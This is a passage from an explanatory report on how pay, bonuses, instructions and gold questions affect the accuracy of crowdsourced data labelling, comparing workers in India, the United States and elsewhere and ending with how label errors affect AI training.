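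In the United States, knowing the purpose raised this measure by 3.9 percentage points, from about 65% to 69%. The result is marginal (p = 0.09, or 0.04 after adjusting for the worker's age and gender, the image and other factors). In India, accuracy was 3.1 points lower in the group that knew the purpose, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

It is not clear that the two countries differ. The two estimates are 7 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to about 14. After the adjustments, they are 5 points apart and the interval includes zero. Indian workers may also have found the task meaningful without hearing about the cancer research. Hearing about it raised their rating of the task's meaning by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.3 points among Americans.

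Workers who expected nobody to keep their work were less accurate in both countries, by 6.1 points in the United States and 8.7 in India. The two drops did not differ significantly. Buyers anywhere may therefore get less accurate labels if labellers believe nobody will use their answers.

Knowing the purpose also led people to do more work. It raised the share who marked at least five images by similar amounts in the two countries, 8.9 percentage points in the United States and 7.0 in India. Chandler and Kapelner had expected a smaller effect in India, because more workers there relied on Mechanical Turk as their main income. The experiments by Medvedev and colleagues might suggest a larger effect there, since non-monetary reasons to work were relatively effective in India.

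These accuracy figures cover only people who finished at least one image, which 85% of the Americans and 67% of the Indians did. Workers first had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz, both without pay. The Indians who stayed may have been unusually patient, so they would probably have been careful whatever they heard about the purpose of the work.

Accuracy may also fall as people mark more images. In the experiment, it was about 14 points lower on images that people marked after their first ten. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that those who marked the most images worked too fast. The rate had also fallen to 2 cents by then, and people may have been tired. The drop was similar in the two countries, at 12 points in the United States and 15 in India.

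### Why the results don't justify low base pay

Although people in poorer countries keep working without extra money in these experiments, Medvedev and colleagues reject this as a reason to pay them less. They write that non-monetary incentives "should not be seen as a substitute for paying a fair wage", and they think the base payment was probably the main reason people took part at all. Their conclusion is about what to add once people already have an adequate salary. *Monetary and Psychological Incentives Across Cultures* also limits the finding to "low-wage work tasks".

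The base payment of $1.30 for at most ten minutes of work gave South Africans at least $7.80 an hour, more than five times their country's minimum wage at the time. They may have continued after the tenth image partly because they felt well paid.

In the game, employers in India averaged 29.8 points a round and workers 11.9, compared with 26.1 and 12.6 in the United States. Indian workers produced more in total, but their employers received the whole gain. If a company cut base pay because of such results, it would take more from people who were already working harder than they had to for no extra pay, and no experiment here tested whether they would keep doing so.

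## Does paying for accuracy work better than paying a higher rate?

The few experiments on accuracy bonuses, which buyers pay only if checked answers are correct, mostly find small gains or none, and the instructions can matter more than the money. In theory, a bonus should be a cheaper way to get good labels than a higher rate, because it gives labellers a direct reason to take care, while a higher rate applies equally to right and wrong labels.

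### A dollar for everyone or a dollar for good work

Ho and colleagues compared the two kinds of payment in their proofreading experiment, where the base payment was $0.50. One group received an extra $1 regardless of how many mistakes they found. Another received the extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the spelling mistakes that other workers had found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers offered only the base payment.

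The accuracy bonus produced the same gain for less money because some workers missed the target. For example, if half the workers reach the target, the buyer pays an average of $1.00 a person instead of $1.50.

Part of the effect may have come from the target itself. The promise to accept any work with one correct answer made workers without a bonus less thorough, but it made no significant difference to those offered a bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that the 75% target gave people a clear goal. No group had the target without the money, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain the target would have produced without the bonus.

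The exact target made little difference, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Shaw and colleagues, in a study that Ho and colleagues review, offered a bonus of 3 cents on top of 30 and saw almost no effect. Yin and colleagues found that the size of the bonus made no difference, but they offered at least 4 cents on top of 1 cent, which may already have been enough to get people's best effort. A tiny bonus may even do harm. Gneezy and Rustichini found that students did worse on IQ questions when paid very little per correct answer than when paid nothing.

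### Clear rules and a £3 bonus

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) compared an accuracy bonus with better instructions on an image-labelling task. The study recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through Prolific, and each person judged whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair.

A third of the labellers had only the vague standard that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Another third had clear rules. These rules allowed no steps at an entrance, but accepted a doorstep or curb of up to 2 centimetres, and required a ramp to be easy to use, safe and fitted with a handrail. The remaining third had incomplete rules, which mentioned doorsteps and ramps but left out the 2-centimetre limit and the handrail.

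About half of the labellers could also earn a £3 bonus. Laux and colleagues picked ten of each person's answers at random and paid the bonus if at least eight were correct. Labellers didn't know which images would count, so they had reason to be careful with all of them.

| Group | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Clear rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
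| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| Clear rules and bonus | 86.7% |

Clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the vague standard, and the bonus raised it by about 2. The 95% confidence interval for the bonus is roughly 0 to 4 points, based on the spread of individual scores. A university degree made slightly more difference than the bonus.

The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among labellers with clear rules, where it added about 2 points. Labellers who took longer over an image were likewise more accurate only if they had clear rules. A labeller who doesn't know that a ramp needs a handrail gains nothing by looking at the ramp for longer. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between labellers, also concludes that the effect of bonuses depends on the difficulty of the task and on clear criteria for judging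 the work.

Still, each combination of instructions and pay had only about 50 people, and those offered the bonus tended to do better under all three sets of instructions. A bonus may therefore help a little even when the instructions are vague.

### Were the rules an unfair advantage?

One of the researchers wrote the answer key by applying the clear rules, so labellers with the vague standard were graded on rules they had never seen. A labeller who thought a gentle ramp without a handrail was usable got the answer wrong, however carefully they had looked. Most of the difference in accuracy came from entrances with a barrier. Labellers with the vague standard got 60% of these right, and those with clear rules got 76%.

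Laux and colleagues reply that the rules come from German building codes, that most of the buildings are in Germany, and that personal opinions about accessibility are not useful here. They add that people given the rules still made mistakes. This is a good reply from the buyer's point of view, because a buyer who wants labels to follow a particular definition has to write it down. But clear rules would probably help less in a task such as finding bicycles, where most people already share the buyer's definition.

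A buyer pays to write the rules only once, regardless of the number of images, but has to pay the bonus each time. If about two-thirds of the labellers earned the bonus, it cost an average of £2 a person and produced 1.9 more correct labels, or roughly £1 per extra correct label. It also increased the time per image by 27%, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds, which would matter to a buyer who pays by the hour. Clear rules added 15% to the time compared with the vague standard.

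### A bonus is not a raise

Nobody in the experiment received a higher guaranteed rate, although the paper's subtitle refers to how "Clear Rules and Higher Pay" improve labelling, and Laux and co-authors later titled a commentary *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025). A labeller who got seven of the ten checked answers right earned no more than one who had no chance of a bonus.

Laux and colleagues also argue that raising pay by two-thirds for labellers on less than $2 an hour would cost little more than a dollar an hour, and that better labels might cover the expense. There are other good reasons for such a raise, but this experiment doesn't show that it would make labels more accurate.

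It is also unclear how large the bonus seemed to the people who could earn it. Laux and colleagues say that they paid £4.50 for the whole study and that the bonus was £3, two-thirds of the base pay. But the message announcing the bonus gave the base pay as £4.50 per hour. The labelling took 4.68 minutes on average, which would earn about 35p at that rate. Labellers who believed the message would have expected the bonus to make up most of their pay for the job. Anyone who expected £4.50 for a few minutes' work was already very well paid without it.

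The experiment did not compare countries, and Laux and colleagues suggest repeating it outside Europe and North America. People who grew up with different buildings might judge the entrances differently, and they might also respond differently to the money. When offered the bonus, people spent about 67 seconds longer on the 100 images. An increase in accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% raises the chance of winning the bonus by about 6 percentage points, which is worth 17p, or about £9 for each extra hour. Someone who could otherwise earn $1.50 an hour has more reason to spend that extra time than someone who could earn £15, so the same bonus might increase care more in Nairobi than in London.

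### Bonuses that made no difference

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that performance-based payment did not improve accuracy. Their 2,784 labellers, all living in the United States, checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted errors in some. Each labeller saw ten tables and decided whether the figure suggested for each was correct.

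Everyone received £1.95, and half could earn another £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. Those offered the bonus rejected slightly more of the suggestions, including correct ones, but their accuracy did not rise.

This bonus was much weaker than the one for judging entrances. A labeller with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p, or about 4% of the base pay. The bonus also depended on beating other people. Someone who expected to finish in the middle had no reason to try harder, because moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile earned nothing extra.

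Extra effort may also have done little to improve accuracy on this task. Labellers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% gave the right answer for one correct figure that looked wrong without specialist knowledge. The time labellers spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy, although those who took longer did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other factors. Labellers spent about 50 seconds on a table, longer than the researchers had expected, so many were probably already trying hard without a bonus.

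Labellers did respond to how much effort a rejection took. Some labellers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click "incorrect". A buyer who wants labellers to report errors may therefore do better by making reporting easy than by adding a prize for a few labellers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for people who checked the accuracy of AI output. Raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without an accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Raters with AI help did slightly worse with a bonus, but this difference was not significant either. However, raters without AI help did better with the bonus on items the AI model had got wrong.

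The gain of 1.6 points among unassisted raters is close to the 1.9 points for building entrances. Both results could reflect the same small benefit, which only one experiment happened to detect. They give little reason to expect a large benefit.

### Hiding the gold questions

To pay for accuracy, a buyer has to find out which answers are correct, usually with gold questions. These work only if labellers can't recognise them.

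Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried two kinds of gold question with 90 labellers on Prolific. Each labeller chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs of chatbot replies. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 labellers, the two gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same questions with an added line that identified them as attention checks and gave the reply to choose. The table shows the labellers' accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

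| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told people what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Accurate and less accurate labellers differed by 11 points on gold questions that looked ordinary and by 7 points on those that didn't, but the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, and with only seven questions, 11 points is less than one answer per person.

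Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so there was no group without it for comparison, and we can't tell whether it made anyone more careful. The results show only that gold questions can help a buyer decide whom to pay or rehire.

To find suitable gold questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model, an AI system that predicts which of two replies people will prefer. They chose the questions for which its predictions had the highest confidence. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions for the top tenth of questions by confidence matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time. People can then remove any unsuitable questions by hand.

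This is cheap, but it produces only easy questions. The seven ordinary questions in the experiment also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment did little to test the close calls where labellers' care may matter most. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using at least a few tens of gold questions, because labellers can learn to recognise a small set.

### All or nothing, or something for each correct answer?

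Labellers received the £3 bonus for judging entrances only if they answered at least eight of the ten checks correctly, with no partial payment for lower scores. How much this kind of bonus rewards extra care depends on how accurate the labeller already is. The table shows how much one more percentage point of accuracy adds to the average bonus, assuming the ten checks are independent.

| Labeller's accuracy | Chance of the bonus | Value of one more point |
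|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 5p |
| 70% | 38% | 8p |
| 80% | 68% | 9p |
| 90% | 93% | 5p |
| 95% | 99% | 2p |

A labeller who is right 95% of the time will almost certainly get the bonus anyway and has little reason to improve. If the buyer instead paid 90p for each correct answer beyond the sixth, one more percentage point of accuracy would be worth 8p to 9p to anyone who was already right at least 80% of the time. A labeller with 80% accuracy would receive an average of £1.84 from this scheme, compared with £2.03 from the all-or-nothing bonus.

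Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this choice mathematically for labellers who compare chatbot replies. They ask how much a buyer loses by having to rely on a limited number of checks instead of seeing directly how careful the labeller is. Their analysis uses these quantities:

- η (eta) is the share of items that the labeller treats carefully. On the others, the labeller picks a reply at random.
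- n is the number of answers the buyer checks.
- c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the result of a check depends on care. The labeller passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2.
- I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about η. Here it equals c²/(1 − c²η²).

If a gold question has an obvious answer, a careful labeller always passes and c is 1. Someone who is careful 90% of the time (η = 0.9) then passes 95% of the checks, and I is about 5.3. If the buyer instead compares the labeller's choices with an expert's on doubtful cases, where even a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert only 75% of the time, c is 0.5 and I is only 0.31 for the same labeller. The buyer therefore learns as much about the labeller from one gold question with an obvious answer as from about 17 of these comparisons.

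### Why more checks help less with an all-or-nothing bonus

Labellers in the model know the payment rule and decide how careful to be by weighing the money against the effort. They also dislike risk, and even a careful labeller can fail checks through bad luck, so the buyer has to offer higher average pay to compensate. This extra pay is the main source of the buyer's loss, and it grows with the variance of the payment.

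With a linear bonus, which rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to

1/(I·n)

The payment depends on the average result of n checks, so good and bad luck cancel out as n grows. Doubling the number of checks halves the variance of the average, and therefore the loss. More informative checks also reduce the loss because they make the labeller's pay depend more on care and less on luck.

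With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to

1/√(I·n·log n)

Adding checks only slowly reduces the risk that a labeller misses the accuracy target, so the extra pay needed to compensate for that risk also falls slowly. With many checks, a labeller whose accuracy is well above the target is extremely unlikely to miss it through bad luck. But the labeller knows this and can save effort by being less careful, so the best choice is to stay only slightly above the target, where there is still a real chance of missing it. As the buyer adds checks, the result becomes more predictable and the labeller can move closer to the target.

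Going from 25 to 100 checks reduces the loss by 75% with a linear bonus and by about 58% with an all-or-nothing one. To halve the loss again, the buyer would need 200 checks with the linear bonus and about 320 with the all-or-nothing one. These formulas describe what happens as the number of checks becomes large, so they don't show which bonus is better when the buyer checks only ten answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no other payment rule can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than a linear one. In an earlier analysis, Frick and colleagues favoured all-or-nothing bonuses, but they assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort. Labellers can be slightly more or less careful, so a continuous scale seems more realistic. But with an all-or-nothing bonus, people know exactly what the buyer expects, which may have helped in the proofreading experiment.

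### Who carries the risk?

If labellers don't mind risk, the loss disappears, because they care only about average pay and a linear bonus based on a single check can give them the right incentive. The number of checks matters because most people dislike risk.

People who need this week's earnings for food or rent probably mind uncertain pay more. On Mechanical Turk, this need is more common among Indian workers than American ones, so an uncertain bonus might have to be larger relative to guaranteed pay to satisfy Indian workers. This would work against the effect predicted earlier, that a given bonus makes workers more careful where other work pays less. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

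Checking more answers would reduce the risk, but it is expensive when the questions are matters of preference. For three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 answers to tell a fully careful labeller from one who often guesses. They suggest showing labellers some questions twice and checking whether the answers match. A careful person may disagree with an expert about which reply is better, but should usually agree with their own earlier choice.

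Checking labellers with repeated questions saves the cost of an expert, but it is a risky basis for a bonus. In the model, careless labellers choose at random. A real careless labeller could pass every repeated question without reading the replies by always picking the longer one. Labellers would have more reason to find such shortcuts if their pay depended on passing.

### Praise and penalties

When quality is hard to check, buyers may try to motivate workers in ways that don't require checking it. In *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing*, Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke (2026) tested praise and a different description of the same payment with more than 5,500 online workers.

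According to the plan for the experiment, *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers* (Adena and Harke, 2021), graduates in the United Kingdom read a newspaper article about a natural disaster, rated the emotions in it and marked passages with certain kinds of information, such as the number of deaths. After each page, some saw a phrase such as "Great work!", some saw a thank-you and others saw a blank screen. The phrases were automatic and did not depend on how well people had rated the article.

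Everyone could also earn 25p for each of three attention checks. For a short article, some read that they would receive at least £0.90, plus 25p for each check they passed. Others read that they could receive up to £1.65, minus 25p for each check they failed. Both descriptions lead to the same pay, but many people find losing 25p worse than not gaining 25p.

Praise made people more satisfied with the job, and describing the payment as something they could lose was somewhat more effective than describing it as a gain. But overall, neither praise nor the way the payment was described had much effect on how well people worked. Everyone had the same money at stake, so the experiment can't show the effect of the 25p payments.

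The attention checks were also very different from the work itself. One asked people to move a slider until the text turned green, which they could do without reading the article. Adena and Harke had worried that people afraid of losing money would do the checked parts correctly and put less effort into everything else. Any accuracy bonus carries this risk if the buyer checks only what is easy to check. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, therefore advises researchers to choose a measure that reflects the task's real goal. A bonus for agreeing with the majority, for example, rewards a labeller for guessing what others will say.

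### Will the buyer really pay?

Workers also have to trust the buyer. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports, from a survey with 148 usable responses, that workers on Mechanical Turk preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay. Many said that a bonus would make them try harder, but some added that it would do so only if the buyer had a good reputation. One pointed out that regular payments arrive within 30 days, whereas buyers can take as long as they like to pay a bonus, "assuming they even do."

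These answers come from a questionnaire, but people in Lagos also chose certainty over higher pay when real wages were at stake. When buyers and labellers on a platform are in different countries, labellers have little chance of enforcing a promised bonus.

According to the survey, bonuses work best when base pay is reasonable and workers trust the buyer. The Ukrainian news project came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Dementieva and colleagues paid 11 cents more for an accepted answer than for a rejected one with sound comments, which is similar to a linear bonus because each accepted answer added the same amount. Labellers gave the main project an average rating of 4.98 out of 5 for pay, task design and the organisers' responsiveness, though people who disliked the system may have left without rating it. The project shows that labellers can accept pay tied to quality, but it does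 not show that such pay made them more accurate, because there was no flat-rate group for comparison.

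## Are labels from lower-wage countries less accurate, and is pay the reason?

Most studies that compare workers in India with workers in the United States find the workers in India somewhat less accurate or less attentive. Low pay can't explain the best-measured gap, because everyone in that comparison worked at the same piece rate. Language, experience and differences in who signs up are more likely causes, although these studies don't measure how much each contributes.

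### Why a gap between countries doesn't show an effect of pay

Countries that differ in pay also differ in other things that affect the accuracy of labels. Labellers may read the instructions in a second language, judge photographs of places they have never seen, work on a phone or get less training. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) surveyed similar numbers of workers in ten countries and found notable differences between countries in who the workers were and how central the work was to their lives. A buyer who compares labels from two countries could therefore be comparing people who label for a living with people who do it for extra money.

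In some projects, pay, labellers and items all differ between countries. *GENDIS* (2026) recruited nine people in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label YouTube comments about gender from their own country. Each worked for about 10 to 12 hours, at a consultant's rate that depended on the country and the person's level. This is a sensible way to find labellers who understand the comments, but if the Kenyan labels turned out worse than the Indian ones, the reason could be the pay, the comments or the particular three people in each team.

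To isolate the effect of pay, a buyer would have to vary it at random within each country and give every worker the same items, whose correct answers are already known. The table shows made-up results for such an experiment.

| Labellers | Accuracy at $2 an hour | Accuracy at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-wage country | 80% | 82% |
| Higher-wage country | 86% | 90% |

On a real marketplace, the buyer might see only the lower-wage group paid $2 and the higher-wage group paid $8, with a gap of 10 percentage points in accuracy. Paying the lower-wage group $8 would narrow that gap by 2 points, to 8.

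The experiment needs items with known answers, because a difference between two groups' labels doesn't show which group is wrong. The items should be equally familiar in both countries, or one country's labellers will have an advantage. Some labellers should learn of the higher rate only after accepting the job, as in Herbst's typing experiment, so that the buyer can tell whether higher pay makes people work harder or attracts better applicants. Since $2 is a poor wage in one country and a decent one in another, the experiment also needs enough different rates to compare people at equal dollar pay and at equal multiples of the local wage. None of the cross-country studies here has all of these features.

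### The same images at the same rate

Chandler and Kapelner's cell-marking experiment comes closest, although it did not vary the rate. Americans and Indians marked images from the same set of ten, at the same falling piece rate, and the researchers knew the exact centre of every cell. The share of cells marked within two pixels of the centre was 5.3 percentage points lower for Indian workers (95% confidence interval about 2 to 8 points). Adjusting for age, gender, the image and other factors made the gap slightly larger.

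The Americans earned an average of $1.50 an hour and the Indians $1.29. That was about a fifth of the American minimum wage and more than four times the Indian one, based on the minimum wages Mankar and colleagues give for the two countries. If accuracy depended mainly on how good the pay was by local standards, the Indians should have been more accurate. Low pay therefore does not explain why they were less accurate than the Americans, though a raise might still have improved their work.

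Poor equipment doesn't seem to be the main reason either. One worker complained that the mouse was too sensitive for accurate clicking, even when zoomed in. But a bad mouse should mostly make people click slightly off the centre, and the gap was almost as large on a looser measure that allowed errors of up to five pixels. On that measure, Americans found 92.4% of the cells and Indians 88.1%, so the Indians more often missed a cell altogether or clicked well away from it.

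A minority of workers who did the task very badly probably accounts for much of this. The middle half of all workers' scores on the looser measure lay between 93% and 97%, well above the Indian average, and scores varied more among Indians than among Americans. For example, if nine workers in ten found 95% of the cells and the tenth found only 25%, the average would be 88%. A buyer could identify such a low-scoring worker with a few gold questions.

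The variation between workers also makes the ideal experiment expensive. With a standard deviation of about 20 points, as on the stricter measure, an experiment would need about 1,600 labellers at each of two pay rates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of pay in one country. To detect a 2-point difference in that effect between two countries, it would need about 3,200 labellers at each rate in each country.

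### Reading in a second language

Language matters more when labelling involves reading. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2012), in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, asked 263 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether pages from books were relevant to a search topic. They compared the answers with existing judgements by participants in a research project. Region was more strongly linked to accuracy than anything else they recorded about the workers, including age, education and personality. Workers in Asia were less accurate than those in America and Europe.

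Kazai and colleagues suspect that many of the Asian workers lacked the necessary language skills. The Asian workers who did well spent significantly longer on the task than others, as one would expect of people reading carefully in a second language. Education was not significantly linked to accuracy, but people who often read books were more accurate.

Under a piece rate, slow readers earn less per hour, so they have more reason to skim. A buyer could pay them more per page, but could also translate the instructions or recruit people who read the language well.

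The same experiment shows how easily the effects of pay and country can be confused. One version paid $0.50 for ten pages, admitted only workers with good records and included several quality checks. A simpler version paid $0.25 and had fewer checks. The better-paid version drew 64% of its workers from America, while the simpler one drew 61% from Asia.

Suppose workers in America are right 80% of the time and all others 60%, whichever version they work on. A group that is 64% American would be 73% accurate, and one that is 39% American would be 68% accurate. The better-paid version would appear 5 points more accurate even if neither the pay nor the checks had changed anyone's work. In the real data, region was also linked to accuracy within each version, where everyone earned the same rate per task.

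### Attention checks in India and the United States

Boas, Christenson and Glick (*Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*, 2018) measured attention to survey questions, not labelling. In late 2015, they recruited at least 1,000 people in each country from each of three sources. One question asked for the most serious problem facing the country, but a sentence in the instructions told people to ignore the question and choose a blank answer. The table shows how many did so.

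| Source of respondents | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 93% | 67% |
| Facebook advertisements | 66% | 32% |
| Panel from the survey company Qualtrics | 40% | 25% |

Indians passed less often than Americans recruited from the same source. Boas and colleagues suggest this was because the Indians were less fluent in English, the language of the survey, and had less experience with online surveys. But Indians on Mechanical Turk did much better than Americans from the Qualtrics panel, so where a buyer recruits can matter more than the workers' country.

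Higher pay didn't go with better results either. Qualtrics told the researchers that its panel members generally receive $1.50 to $2.50 for a survey in both countries. An Indian response on Mechanical Turk cost 43 cents, which leaves roughly 31 cents for the worker after Amazon's commission. The Indians on the panel therefore probably earned about five to eight times as much as those on Mechanical Turk, yet far fewer of them passed.

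The two groups also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the money made them careless. On Mechanical Turk, Boas and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95%. Many of these workers took surveys several times a week and may have recognised the trick. They also don't represent India as a whole, since nearly half of them lived in Tamil Nadu, a state with 6% of the population.

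Other survey research has found similar results. Litman and colleagues found lower-quality answers from India even at the highest pay rate they tried. *From WEIRD to GREAT?* reports that people on Toloka and Besample, two platforms that recruit outside the West, failed attention checks more often than people on platforms with mostly Western participants.

Mechanical Turk may also have changed since 2015. Kay's *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (2025) set out to demonstrate the platform's problems using 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Older comparisons between countries may therefore not describe the platform's current workers.

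### Workers who hide where they live

Comparisons between countries also depend on knowing where workers are. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, checked the IP addresses of people who answered their Mechanical Turk surveys, which were all meant only for workers in the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents connected from abroad or through a server that hides the user's location.

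To see how well these people answered, Kennedy and colleagues ran two surveys with five checks. Three checks tested whether people's ages matched their birth years, whether they named a real city and whether they later recognised that city in a list. The other two tested whether people could describe the survey's main task and whether their comments made sense. The table shows how many people failed at least one check. The figures for the $2.00 survey leave out people who had already failed two simpler attention checks.

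| Respondents | Survey paying $0.75 | Survey paying $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| American address, location not hidden | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Location hidden | 23.9% | 48.2% |
| Foreign address | 32.0% | 31.9% |

Workers wrongly counted as American make American work look worse than it is. In the $0.75 survey, 6.8% of the supposedly American sample failed a check, more than twice the rate among people who did seem to be in the United States. Comparing such a sample with openly Indian workers would therefore understate the gap between the countries.

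The figures are a poor guide to how well foreign workers do in general. These respondents had got around a rule, so they may be less honest than other workers in the same countries. Someone who has never lived in the United States may also struggle to name an American city and state, even if they read the question carefully.

Higher pay may attract more respondents with hidden or foreign locations. They made up about 17% of respondents to the survey paying $0.75 and 26% of respondents to the one paying $2.00. But the $2.00 survey also dropped the requirement that workers had completed 100 earlier tasks, which Kennedy and colleagues think may have let in more people who gave poor answers.

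Questions about American life screen out only some of the people who falsely claim to live in the United States. O’Brochta and Parikh (2021), in *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, surveyed workers in India and found that 26% passed questions researchers use to detect foreign workers, while 3% claimed to be in the United States. If 20 of 100 people in a US-only survey were really in India and passed at that 26% rate, while all 80 Americans passed, about five of the 20 would remain, making up 6% of the final sample.

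Changing a survey's eligibility rules can work better than adding trick questions. O'Brochta and Parikh found that Indian workers were more likely to report their location correctly when the survey had no US requirement and admitted only Master Workers, whom Amazon selects for their strong records. Many workers who lie about their location may do so to get work that is closed to them.

Some of the deception is organised. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* describes recent US indictments over schemes that paid people to pose as genuine survey takers and hide their locations.

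### Mistakes and honest disagreement

When a question has no single correct answer, labellers in two countries can differ without either group being wrong. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers and argue in *The Consensus Trap* that researchers too often treat disagreement as error. They mention work on street safety, where men's judgements miss the risks that women experience. If most labellers are men, majority voting may mark a street as safe and count the women's answers as mistakes. Those answers would be just as valid and useful if the labellers were paid more.

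Thennal D K and Hatzel recruited labellers in both India and Nigeria because people there might interpret stories differently. One labeller from each country judged each set of stories, for the same $1.30, and the two agreed 86% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so whenever they agreed, both were right or both were wrong. The two groups' accuracy can therefore differ by at most 14 percentage points.

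Nine of the 14 disagreements were in the 36 sets where labellers chose between stories by two AI models, neither of which had written the comparison story. These sets may not have had a clear answer. Each set had only one label from each country, so Thennal D K and Hatzel can't show whether two Indians would have agreed more often than an Indian and a Nigerian.

Both groups received equal pay, so a difference in the dollar rate can't explain the disagreements. The groups could still differ in what the money buys, what the labellers could earn elsewhere and what kind of person takes the job. The study also doesn't show how either group would have worked for 50 cents, or how they compare with labellers in a rich country.

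Alexis Chávez reports for Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, that Mechanical Turk pays workers in gift cards instead of money. A gift card that can only be spent at Amazon may be worth much less than the same amount of money to someone who needs to pay rent.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) recruited 160 people in France, Germany and the United States to read handwritten digits. It found no notable regional differences in their labels, even though people in these countries write some digits, such as 1 and 7, differently. All the labellers had nearly perfect approval ratings, and the study kept only those who identified three clear test digits correctly. All three countries also have high wages, so we can't infer much from this result about labellers in Kenya or India.

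### What labellers say limits their accuracy

Labellers in rich and poor countries describe many of the same problems. In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Many also complained of short time limits and unclear standards.

Accounts from poorer countries are similar. For Data Workers' Inquiry, Yasser Yousef Alrayes made a short film about the inadequate training of data workers in Syria. A Brazilian worker called Ruba made a video about strict control of time and quality under rules that workers can't see. These are individual accounts, and neither they nor the American survey measured accuracy. But inadequate training and unclear rules could plausibly lower accuracy substantially, since clear rules raised it by almost 11 points when labellers judged building entrances. If labellers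 in one country get worse training than those in another, their labels may be worse whatever they are paid.

Labellers may also give the answer they think the buyer wants instead of the one they believe is right. According to Munir and colleagues, people in insecure data work do this to avoid losing money. The problem is likely to be bigger when the buyer and the labeller live in different countries and see things differently.

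Suppose a labeller in Nairobi finds a comment insulting but sees a 70% chance that the buyer will accept only "not insulting". If an accepted answer pays 10 cents, the honest answer earns 3 cents on average and "not insulting" earns 7. Doubling the pay to 20 cents also doubles the average gain from hiding what the labeller thinks, from 4 cents to 8. The buyer would see more agreement and might take it for better work. Paying for every honest answer, whether or not it matches the expected one, would remove that gain, but the buyer would then need another way to catch people who don't read the comments.

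## What do labelling errors do to AI systems, and is higher pay the best remedy?

Wrong labels in a dataset, known as label noise, distort test scores and can lead an AI system to learn the wrong rule. The harm depends heavily on whether the errors are random or lean in one direction. Higher pay is rarely the cheapest way to prevent these errors. Clearer instructions, or a second and third opinion on each item, usually improve accuracy more for the same money.

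### Random errors and errors in one direction

Suppose labellers sort photographs by whether they show a bicycle, and each label has the same chance e of being wrong. If a share p of similar photographs really show a bicycle, the share labelled "bicycle" is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e at 10%, if 80% of a group of photographs show a bicycle, workers will label 74% of them as showing one, on average. If 30% show a bicycle, workers will label 34% that way. The labelled share is above half exactly when the true share is, so a system that learns the more common answer still learns the right one if it sees enough photographs.

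Random errors therefore mainly make training more expensive. An error rate of e shrinks the difference between the two groups by a factor of 1 − 2e, and for close calls the number of labels needed grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². Training then needs about 1.6 times as many labels at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that are mostly in one direction. If labellers miss 40% of bicycles and never mark one that isn't there, a system that learns to give the more common label will answer "bicycle" only when the true chance of one is above 83%. Among photographs with a 70% chance of showing a bicycle, only 42% would be labelled as showing one, so the system would answer "no bicycle" for all of them. Another million photographs labelled the same way would not change that.

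Poor pay could lead to random or systematic errors. Workers who click without looking make random errors, while those who hurry through crowded street scenes probably make systematic ones by skipping small and distant objects.

### Wrong preferences in chatbot training

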